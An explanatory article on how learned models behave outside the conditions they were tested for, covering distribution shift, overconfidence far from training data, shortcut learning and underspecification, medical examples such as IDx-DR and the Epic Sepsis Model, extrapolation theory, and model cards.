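# Using a learned model outside the conditions it was designed for

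## What are the application conditions of a learned model?

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs that is fitted to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. A spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam", a retinal grading system takes photographs of the back of the eye and returns a finding about eye disease, and a large language model takes text and returns more text. People usually test a model before relying on it, but they can count on its score only in circumstances like those of the test. The application conditions of a learned model are the circumstances in which people can expect its tested performance to hold: the population, the kind of input, how people measure inputs and outcomes, what they use the output for, and the setting in which they use the model.

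*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) describes a closely related engineering concept, the application scope. Kläs treats it as a statistical population with limits in time, in place and in the facts about its members. His example is the set of all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017, so a sign reader tested on 2016 data could leave its scope even within Germany. The application scope does not include purpose, since a set of road signs does not determine what anyone may use the readings for.

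### What a test score claims

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set out the standard account. Developers collect examples, each an input X with its correct label Y, and assume that all of them are random draws from one probability distribution P. This is the training distribution: the process that produced the training data, including which patients came to the clinic and which camera photographed them. The accuracy of a model f is the probability that a fresh draw (X, Y) from P satisfies f(X) = Y. Developers use some of the examples to choose f and hold back the rest as a test set. Because the held-back cases played no part in the choice, the share that f gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For n test cases and any margin t,

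Pr( |test score − accuracy| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

With 1,000 test cases, the chance of missing the true accuracy by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%.

This guarantee is strong but narrow. It covers only P, and it applies before anyone draws the test cases, so an unlucky sample can still be misleading. It no longer holds once developers start using the test results to pick a better f.

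Now let Q be the distribution of cases that the model meets in use, and let ℓ be a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. There are then two errors to keep apart:

- error under P = the average of ℓ(Y, f(X)) when (X, Y) comes from P
- error under Q = the average of ℓ(Y, f(X)) when (X, Y) comes from Q

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the same two definitions, with "source" for P and "target" for Q. Held-out test data give an estimate of the error under P, but the user needs the error under Q. Grote and colleagues point out that statistical learning theory offers no guarantee about that error. Estimating it requires either an assumption about how Q relates to P or tests of the model on cases from Q.

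Carbone (2022), in *When not to use machine learning*, recommends that a test set contain cases that played no part in building the model and that resemble the cases the model will face. Splitting one database at random ensures only the first. To check the second, Carbone suggests mixing cases from the database with cases the model will face, drawing some at random, and seeing whether a person can easily tell which source each came from. If so, the two sets differ in distribution. They may still differ if the person can't tell, because, as Carbone notes, changes too small for a person to see can also ruin a model's output.

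### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between P and Q. The usual classification starts from two ways of factoring the joint distribution, given compactly in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025):

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each outcome given the input. Each kind of shift changes one factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) and leaves the other factor fixed.

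- Covariate shift, in the inputs: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays. Engineers train a vision model on daytime images and run it at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).
- Label shift, in how common each outcome is: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays. Prevention makes an infection rarer while its clinical picture remains the same, as in *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025).
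- Concept shift or concept drift, in the relation between input and outcome: P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays. The COVID-19 virus mutated, and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value; Grote and colleagues use this case.

Covariate shift changes how often different inputs occur but not the correct label for each input. It raises a model's error when inputs the model handles badly become more common. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of daytime pictures and 30% of night pictures. On a test set with 5% night pictures, its error is 3.4%. In a deployment where half the pictures are taken at night, the same classifier's error is 16%. As a medical example, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a hypothetical glucose monitoring system trained on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. Diabetes could be equally common in both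 groups even though the inputs differ greatly.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates concept shift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to because it changes the quantity that a supervised model estimates.

Real shifts rarely change only one thing. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the requirement that P(Y | X) stay fixed when the patient population changes, because an unmeasured factor may affect both the inputs and the outcome. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) lists causes of shift that can act together, including demographics, disease prevalence, workflow and testing protocols, all of which can change over time or when a model moves to another hospital.

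It is also not always possible to tell which shift has occurred. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. For example, if a clinic starts to see more damaged retinas in unlabeled cases, it can tell that P(X) has changed, but either shift could explain the change. The correction still depends on which shift is assumed. A given photograph should get the same probability of disease as before under covariate shift, but under label shift that probability should rise or fall with the frequency of the disease.

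Chen and Xia raise a more basic problem, which is that the training distribution P determines P(Y | X) only for inputs that can occur under P. If no night image could have entered the training data, then the claim "the relation between night images and their labels has changed since training" has no definite truth value, because there was no earlier relation to compare with. They propose matching each new input mainly with nearby training inputs and comparing the labels across the pairs. This gives a definite quantity, but one that depends on the chosen measure of distance.

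The names also vary. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes, such as a disease that no training label covered.

### The same test where the disease is rarer

Under label shift, a model can keep the same headline score and still become much less useful. For example, suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of people who do not).

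| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people, and how many the test flags | 200, of whom 180 | 20, of whom 18 |
| Healthy people, and how many the test flags | 800, of whom 80 | 980, of whom 98 |
| Positive calls that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| Negative calls that are right | 720 of 740 (97%) | 882 of 884 (99.8%) |
| All calls that are right | 90% | 90% |

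Sensitivity and specificity stay the same because P(X | Y) has not changed, so images of sick people look as they did before, and so do images of healthy people. The overall error is 10% under both P and Q. However, a positive result is probably right under P and probably wrong under Q. A negative result is slightly more likely to be right under Q, which helps anyone who uses the test to rule out disease.

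Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, provides real examples of both ends of the table. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites and reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. About 24% of the 819 patients they could fully analyse had the disease, and 173 of the 238 positive calls (73%) were right. The disease was this common partly because the trial recruited 319 of these patients through an enrichment strategy. Of those 319, 101 had the disease, compared with 97 of the other 500.

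*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) tested a different system at a single practice in Western Australia. Its specificity was 92%, against 93% in an earlier validation on stored images. It flagged 17 of 193 patients, of whom 2 had disease serious enough to refer, and it was right about the other 176. The researchers attributed the false alarms to the low frequency of such disease, which about 1% of these patients had, compared with roughly a third in the image databases used for earlier validations. Two patients with such disease are too few to give a usable estimate of sensitivity. Frequency was also not the only difference, since reflections from a dirty lens and uneven lighting caused some of the false alarms. But the fall in the share of positive calls that were correct is about what the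 lower frequency predicts.

### An odd input, an excluded patient, another purpose

IDx-DR is now sold as LumineticsCore. *Indications for Use*, from its maker, Digital Diagnostics, shows that a case can fall outside the model's conditions in quite different ways.

Some exclusions concern the input. The page rules out images that are blurred, not in colour, scanned, or taken with any camera other than one named Topcon model. Such an image is an out-of-distribution input if the training distribution would not have produced it, and the image usually contains some sign of the problem. The idea is less clear for the largest models. Grote and colleagues ask whether "inside" and "outside" the training distribution still mean much for a model trained on text from virtually the whole internet.

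Other exclusions concern the patient or the setting. LumineticsCore is for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It is not for patients who are pregnant or have had retinal surgery. Even a sharp colour photograph from the right camera may not show that a patient is pregnant, so someone has to ask her.

A model's application conditions also include its purpose. Digital Diagnostics warns users not to use the system to screen for glaucoma or for diabetes itself. In these uses, the patient and the photograph can both be ordinary, but the question has changed. None of the three shifts describes this change, because they all compare two distributions over the same outcome Y. In the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can indicate glaucoma, and the system did not flag 6 of them. Those six outputs may all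 have been correct about retinopathy, but they would have been misleading as evidence that the eye was healthy.

Changing how the outcome is defined can have a similar effect, even when the purpose sounds the same. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, reports one validation in which IDx-DR detected 91% of referable cases by one grading standard and 68% by another. The device and the patients were the same, so a reported sensitivity of 91% is incomplete without the grading standard.

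### Three ways to specify the conditions

The maker can write the conditions down in an intended-use statement, as Digital Diagnostics does. The statement can cover purpose and population as well as inputs, but it only has an effect if someone reads it and acts on it.

A gate is a check that determines, case by case, whether people may use the model's output. Kläs describes two kinds of automatic gate. One monitors known limits, for instance whether a car with a German sign reader is still in Germany. The other, novelty detection, looks for inputs unlike the earlier data, so it may catch limits that nobody thought of at design time. IDx-DR has a gate, a separate algorithm that checks focus, colour balance, exposure and field of view before the diagnostic algorithm gives a finding. In the trial it withheld a result from 33 of 852 patients. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a withheld result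 is not evidence that the patient is healthy. Digital Diagnostics tells users to re-test such patients or refer them to an eye specialist.

Abstention means that the model itself declines to give a definite answer, or to act, on a given case. A classifier that returns probabilities can abstain whenever its highest probability falls below a threshold, and a language model can reply "I don't know". To a nurse at the screen, this may look the same as a closed gate, but the two decisions are based on different information. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) contrasts a model's own uncertainty estimate with an outside "wrapper", which has a separate component that estimates the chance that the case is out of scope. Kläs gives a reason to prefer a separate component. Low resolution helps predict that an image classifier will err, but because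 it doesn't help recognise the object, training tends to discard this information, and the model then can't use it to decide when to abstain.

### Leaving the conditions is not the same as erring

A model's output can be right or wrong whether or not the case meets the model's application conditions. The top row of the table below uses counts from the IDx-DR trial. The bottom row is an illustrative example in which a model built to read German road signs is used on an American road.

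| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | 729 of 819 patients | 90 of 819 patients: 25 missed cases and 65 false alarms |
| Conditions unmet | It recognises a red octagonal stop sign, which both countries use | It takes a yellow diamond for a priority road, the German meaning, where the American sign warns of a hazard |

Carbone gives scientific examples of the bottom row. Models trained on simulated data have predicted nanoparticle sizes well from real measurements, but the move from simulation to experiment works much less well for X-ray spectra from a wide range of crystal structures. When a model is used outside its conditions, its test score is no longer evidence that its output is right, though it may be. Carbone's rule for that situation is that a model should not be used if nobody can check its performance in the intended use.

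Safety engineers go further and count every case outside the scope as a failure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) does so because the inputs outside are endless and no test can represent them. If e is the failure rate inside the scope and p the share of cases outside it, then

overall failure rate ≤ e(1 − p) + p.

This is a precaution, not a finding about how often such outputs are wrong. It still has a large effect on the bound, which is about 2.1% when e is 0.1% and p is 2%. Nearly all of that comes from p, so more testing inside the scope would hardly lower the bound, and the effort has to go into estimating p. For traffic signs, the paper bases that estimate on where the fleet has driven, on recorded images and on how often signs have changed. The estimate rises as the model ages.

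## Why does a model give no sign outside its conditions, and how much worse does it do?

A learned model returns an output for every input in the right format, including inputs far outside the conditions it was designed for. A classifier for photographs of the eye treats each photograph as a grid of numbers and does the same arithmetic whether the picture shows a retina or a car park. Unless the developers add a check, no step compares the input with the training data.

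### A straight line beyond its data

A straight line is one of the simplest learned models. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training picks the line with the smallest average squared error. That line is y = x − 1/6.

| x | Truth (x²) | Line (x − 1/6) | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
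| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.83 | 6.17 |

Between 0 and 1, the line's error is at most 1/6. At x = 3 the error is 37 times that, but the line's output, 2.83, doesn't look suspicious. A held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the test inputs would also lie between 0 and 1.

Other models go wrong differently. A decision tree sorts cases into groups and returns the average training label of the group, so at x = 3 it returns 1 at most. A parabola fitted to the same data returns exactly 9, but only because the truth happens to be a parabola. Compare x² with

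g(x) = x² + 0.001 · (16u⁵ − 20u³ + 5u), where u = 2x − 1.

For x between 0 and 1, the bracket stays between −1 and 1, so the two functions never differ by more than 0.001. At x = 3, the bracket equals 47,525 and g(3) is about 56.5. If the measurements are off by more than 0.001, you can't tell from a data set of ordinary size from that range whether the true value at x = 3 is 9 or about 56.5.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) explains that flexible models such as neural networks assume almost nothing about the process that produced the data. That helps where data are dense, but where there are no data the model's behaviour is arbitrary. Any guarantee about those regions therefore needs an extra assumption.

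### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Most classifiers return a confidence along with the label, and a low confidence could in principle serve as a warning. But in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of networks returns high confidence when the input is far enough from the training data. These networks combine weighted sums with ReLU, an operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero.

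1. Weighted sums and ReLUs together give a function made of linear pieces. The space of inputs divides into finitely many regions, and within each region the score of class k follows a linear formula, f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k.
2. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a ray. A straight ray cannot leave one of these regions and come back, because the regions are convex. Since there are only finitely many of them, the ray must at some point enter a region that it never leaves.
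3. In that last region the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The gap between the leading class and every other class then grows in proportion to α, as long as no two classes share exactly the same v.
4. The usual formula for confidence, the softmax, gives the leading class 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes). As the gaps grow, this approaches 1.

With two classes whose scores differ by α, confidence is 73% at α = 1, 95% at α = 3 and 99.995% at α = 10. The network's scores continue in straight lines beyond its data, much as y = x − 1/6 does, and the softmax turns the gap between those lines into confidence. Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all scores by a constant, but this only delays the rise: with a divisor of 10, confidence still reaches 95% at α = 30. Abstaining when confidence is below a threshold doesn't catch these inputs either.

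The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues checked how much protection this gives. They scaled up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. Each of their four ordinary classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

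They also tested networks on real pictures unlike the training images. A network trained to sort photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles averaged 95% confidence on its own test images. On photographs of house numbers it averaged 80%, although every answer was wrong because none of the ten classes was a number. The confidence of a network for handwritten digits fell somewhat more, from an average of 99% on digits to 82% on letters and 65% on pictures of clothing. So confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images, and programs can use that to help detect them, but it often stays high enough to mislead a user.

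Models that learn from data can avoid this overconfidence. In an older design, the radial basis function network, every score is a sum of bumps centred on training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps fade to nothing and the confidence spreads evenly over the classes. Different training can also reduce overconfidence in ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confidence on them, which cut a ten-class network's confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, the level of a pure guess. The error on ordinary test images did not rise. But confidence stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of object, which resembled the familiar images.

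### Shortcuts

A model can also fail on inputs that look normal. This happens when it has learned to rely on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in the new setting. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that Winkler and colleagues examined in 2019. The network relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. In use, the network would help make the diagnosis, so the marks would not be there yet.

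Testing doesn't catch this, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a clinic has photographs of 1,000 lesions, 200 of them cancerous, and doctors have marked 180 of the cancers and 40 of the harmless lesions in ink. The rule "ink means cancer" is right about the 180 marked cancers and the 760 unmarked harmless lesions, or 94% of the total. It also scores about 94% on held-out photographs from the same clinic, because they contain the same marks. Without ink, the rule calls every lesion harmless and misses all 200 cancers.

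More data from the same clinic would not fix this. The doctors may have used information that the photograph doesn't contain, such as how the lesion felt or how fast it had grown. If they did, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, the most accurate possible model for the training distribution would have to use the ink. A developer who picks the model with the best test score would then be favoring models that use the ink.

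### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues mainly study a different failure, in which at least one of the models with the best test scores would work well in the new setting, but nothing in training favors it over the others. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. These models can behave quite differently on other data, and arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, determine which one the developer gets.

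Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early weeks equally well. If the epidemic runs its course, however, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second, so the forecast can be off by a factor of six even though the equations are exactly right.

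D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random starting point. They did something similar with 30 copies of a bigger network, BiT, which had first trained on a far larger collection of images. They tested all the copies on ordinary images, on distorted ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

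| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped, since that score had no clear relation to performance on the distorted images. But accuracy on pixelated images fell by 56 points on average, while the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points. Underspecification explains why two apparently identical models perform differently, but most of the drop here has some other cause. The larger network with more training data also lost much less, though its accuracy still fell by 31 points.

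The effect also appeared in medical models. The researchers trained ten versions of a model for diabetic retinopathy, again changing only the random start, and tested them on images from a type of camera that had supplied no training images. They compared the versions by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The versions' scores varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, by more than chance would easily explain. For two of the versions, the researchers also compared the stated probability of disease with how often disease was present. These matched closely on the four familiar types of camera but not on the new one. A hospital that bought a new camera could therefore get different results depending on which of two equally well-tested versions it owned.

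Linear models can have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so the models could use different ones and still do about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied far more on other subjects in the same database, and a model's rank in the British group was a poor guide to its rank in the other group (rank correlation 0.135).

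Chance can even affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to score how similar two sentences are, and all the versions matched human ratings about equally well. They then measured how closely each version's associations of professions with men or women followed American employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

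### What a guarantee would require

The best-known bound on a model's error in use comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to problems with two classes. As before, P is the training distribution and Q the distribution of cases in use. Let H be the set of all functions that training could return. Then for every f in H,

error under Q ≤ error under P + d(P, Q) + λ.

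Any two functions in H disagree on some share of cases under P and some share under Q. The distance d(P, Q) is the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of functions in H. It depends only on inputs, so developers can in principle estimate it from unlabelled cases.

The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error under P and error under Q that any single function in H can reach. If some function in H does well in both settings, λ is small.

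To prove the bound, let h be the function that reaches λ. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or f and h disagree, so the error of f under Q is at most the error of h under Q plus the rate at which f and h disagree under Q. That rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement under P. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors under P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

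Estimating λ requires labels from the new setting, because one of its two terms is an error under Q. Suppose a second clinic photographs the same kinds of patients with the same camera but records its findings in reverse, with 1 for healthy and 0 for diseased. The inputs match, so d is zero, but a model that was perfect at the first clinic is wrong about every patient in the second clinic's records. Here λ equals 1 and accounts for the whole error, yet unlabelled images from the second clinic would give no sign of a problem. A stricter definition of disease at the second clinic would also raise λ without changing d, though by less.

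With a modest number of labelled cases from Q, the user can estimate the error rate on Q directly, though roughly, and does not need the bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on 100 labelled cases drawn at random from Q has only about a 2% chance of being 15 percentage points or more away from the true error rate.

### From one hospital to the next

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind. They trained a network to recognise breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using small patches cut from images of tissue. The tissue came from two Dutch hospitals that prepared and stained it differently. Each supplied ten slides on which pathologists had marked the cancer. In each of five runs, they trained the network on eight slides from one hospital, then tested it on that hospital's other two and on all 34,904 patches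 from the second hospital.

The average AUROC over the five runs was 0.98 (standard deviation 0.02) at the first hospital and 0.94 (standard deviation 0.01) at the second. Most of the model's ability carried over, but the share of pairs in which it ranked a healthy patch above a cancerous one tripled, from about 2% to 6%.

In one of the trained networks, the errors were concentrated on unfamiliar patches. Pizzochero and Ratti used the numbers the network computes just before its answer to measure how far each patch from the second hospital was from the ten most similar training patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance was 0.11 for patches the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The network's confidence also gave a visible warning, because among the correct answers it was close to 100% for familiar patches and fell steadily for less familiar ones.

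This finding is compatible with the result of Hein and colleagues because the two concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. The least familiar of the correctly classified patches lay in the gap between the training examples of cancerous and healthy tissue, where the two classes get similar scores. The inputs in the theorem lie far beyond all the examples, where one class scores well above the others. Low confidence may therefore be useful for detecting inputs that fall between the known classes but unreliable for detecting those that resemble neither. Pizzochero and Ratti computed the relation between confidence and distance only for correct answers, so their result doesn't show how many wrong answers had high confidence.

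The experiment also covers only twenty slides from two hospitals in one country. AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If the second hospital's stain raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a fixed alarm threshold would produce many more false alarms.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, a large American maker of hospital record software, has had many more outside tests. It uses a patient's electronic record to calculate their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Treatment has to start early. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 was a regression model with fixed coefficients, so a given value in the record counted the same in every hospital.

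In a study covered in HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and measured an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

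The new hospital does not account for all of that gap. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The Michigan team thought that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. The two figures therefore measure performance on different outcomes. The timing also differed, since the Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, when an alert may be correct but comes too late to help.

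Later studies found both better and worse results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of version 1 ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matched Epic's best figure. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A shift in the patient population would produce this pattern, although such hospitals differ in other ways too.

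Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled the outside tests of Epic's models published up to August 2025. TechTarget reported that the review covered 22 studies and 34 sites and that the sepsis model averaged 0.65. Epic's models for patient deterioration and unplanned readmission averaged 0.79 and 0.70. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* concludes that the models generally scored lower than Epic had reported and that results varied widely between studies. An average of such different results is a poor guide to how a model will perform at the next hospital, so the review recommends that each hospital run its own test.

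Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaces the regression with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital system trains it on its own patients, with a standard clinical definition of sepsis as the outcome. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The lowest of these is close to the best result for version 1.

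Local training may explain the improvement, since it brings the training distribution closer to the cases in use. But Epic changed the type of model and the definition of the outcome at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause. Many studies also use each patient's highest score from the whole stay, while others judge every prediction separately, and the two methods can give different results. Even with local training, performance varied a great deal between the four hospital systems. Staff had a great many alerts to deal with, and most were not followed by sepsis.

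### How much the choice of model matters

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of model on the same shifts in the data, whereas studies of hospitals usually follow one model from place to place. The first was LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. The second, their own design, adds up smooth curves for single variables and smooth surfaces for pairs of variables. The data were tables of numbers, such as house prices or the strength of concrete.

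For each table, a search program looked for a connected region in the middle of the data that was hard to predict from the rest. The researchers removed that region from the training data and tested the models on it. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. Across the 22 tables in the final comparison, R² fell by an average of 0.55 for LightGBM and 0.30 for the smooth model, and the smooth model had the smaller drop on 18 of them.

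A single table of laptop prices contributes much of the average difference. Without it, the smooth model's advantage shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. The absolute losses don't carry over to practice. The search program selected difficult regions by design, which makes the losses larger than a typical shift would, but Dimitriadis and colleagues also dropped 13 tables on which both models failed completely, which makes them smaller. The comparison between the models is more informative. The smooth model assumes smoothness where data are missing, and in these tables that assumption was right more often than the decision tree's assumption of flat steps.

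### When extrapolation works

Models often do better in new settings than one would expect from the general bounds. One reason is that new cases can resemble the training data. Pizzochero and Ratti tested ESM-2, a model that fills in hidden parts of protein sequences, on 300 proteins whose database entries dated from 2026, about five years after its training data ended. The proteins for which it answered correctly were fairly similar to sequences from the training database, because most newly listed proteins are related to known ones.

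Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, worked out when a truly new case remains recognisable. They split the causes of an image into those that fix the label and those that don't. If a change affects only a limited part of the image, such as the background, the label is recoverable however extreme the change is, so a cow on the moon can still be recognised as a cow. If the change affects every pixel, as a new camera angle does, it has to be moderate and the classes have to be clearly distinct, because a cat seen from behind may look like some other animal.

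These results assume that the part of the input that determines the label appeared in training and that the label depends on nothing else, so they don't cover new classes or changes in what the labels mean. They also describe what a suitable method could recover, which an ordinary classifier may not. For example, a classifier that had learned to recognise cows by the grass under them would still fail on a picture of a cow on the moon.

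*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) shows that the usual error bounds for numerical predictions can be pessimistic. These bounds add a penalty for the distance between the training distribution and the one the model is used on, and more training data does not shrink it. If the range of every input widens by the same percentage, the distance grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the penalty for a model with 10,000 inputs is 100 times that for a model with one. But in two experiments, on aircraft wing weight and fluid flow, the error outside the training range kept falling as the researchers added data, though more slowly than the error inside it.

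They then proved that this must happen for functions that are smooth enough. Suppose that every training input lies between −1 and 1 and every input in use lies between −ω and ω. Each variable has a number b that is small if the function is very smooth in that variable. Let B be the sum of these numbers and ε a fixed allowance. If the b's shrink quickly enough from one variable to the next, and if

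(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1),

then with m training examples and no measurement error, the largest error anywhere in the wider range shrinks roughly like m^(1 − 1/p). The number p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p means faster learning but a stricter condition. With p = 1/2, for example, the error shrinks roughly like 1/m. The factor in front of B is then 2.8 if the range is 10% wider than in training and 51 if it is twice as wide. So doubling the range requires a B about 18 times smaller than widening it by a tenth.

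The smoothness condition limits functions like g in the earlier example, which stay close to x² on the training range and move far from it outside that range. Adcock and colleagues note that many equations in physics and engineering have solutions that are smooth enough. A user who knows that a problem is of this type has reason to trust a model somewhat beyond its data. However, the theorem covers particular families of polynomials and networks, and it gives no such reason for a model that uses hospital records, because nobody can be sure that the relation between a blood test and sepsis is smooth enough.

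The physics of weather is well understood, but learned weather models still have trouble with extremes. Engelke and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models did worse than physical models on record-breaking events, which by definition exceed everything in the training data. They recommend extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that supplies an assumption about such events. Under fairly mild conditions, values above a high threshold approximately follow a curve from a known family, the generalized Pareto distributions. Statisticians can fit the curve to moderately extreme observations and extend it to rarer ones.

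Suppose a river exceeds 5 metres on 1% of days, and the question is which level it exceeds on 0.01% of days. The curve has a scale σ and a shape γ, and the answer is

5 + (σ/γ) · (100^γ − 1) metres.

With σ = 0.5, this gives 7.9 metres if γ = 0.1 and 10 metres if γ = 0.3. The theory narrows the curve to one family, but the statistician still has to estimate γ from the few days when the river was already high.

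## How fully do makers write the conditions down?

A model's output usually looks normal even when a case falls outside the conditions the model was designed for, so users often depend on what the maker wrote about those conditions. For a medical device, that document is a statement of intended use, which the maker needs to get the device onto the market. For most other models, it is at best a model card, a short document that developers publish with the model.

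### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format. They wanted something like the datasheets of the electronics industry, which give a component's performance under different test conditions. Their card has nine sections, and the section on intended use has three fields:

- Primary intended uses are the tasks the developers had in mind, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest.
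- Primary intended users are the people the developers built the model for, such as hobbyists or companies.
- Out-of-scope uses are those that somebody might well try but that the model doesn't suit. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", a token being a word or part of a word.

Other sections of the card give test results for different groups of people, different instruments (such as cameras), and different surroundings (such as poor light). A complete card would therefore cover most of a model's application conditions.

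Mitchell and colleagues wrote a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. They intended it for fun applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures, and for describing pictures to blind people. They ruled out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling, not what the person felt. In the test results, the program's reports of a smile were wrong most often for older men. They also state in the card that the test data contain no information on race or skin type, so nobody checked for differences between those groups.

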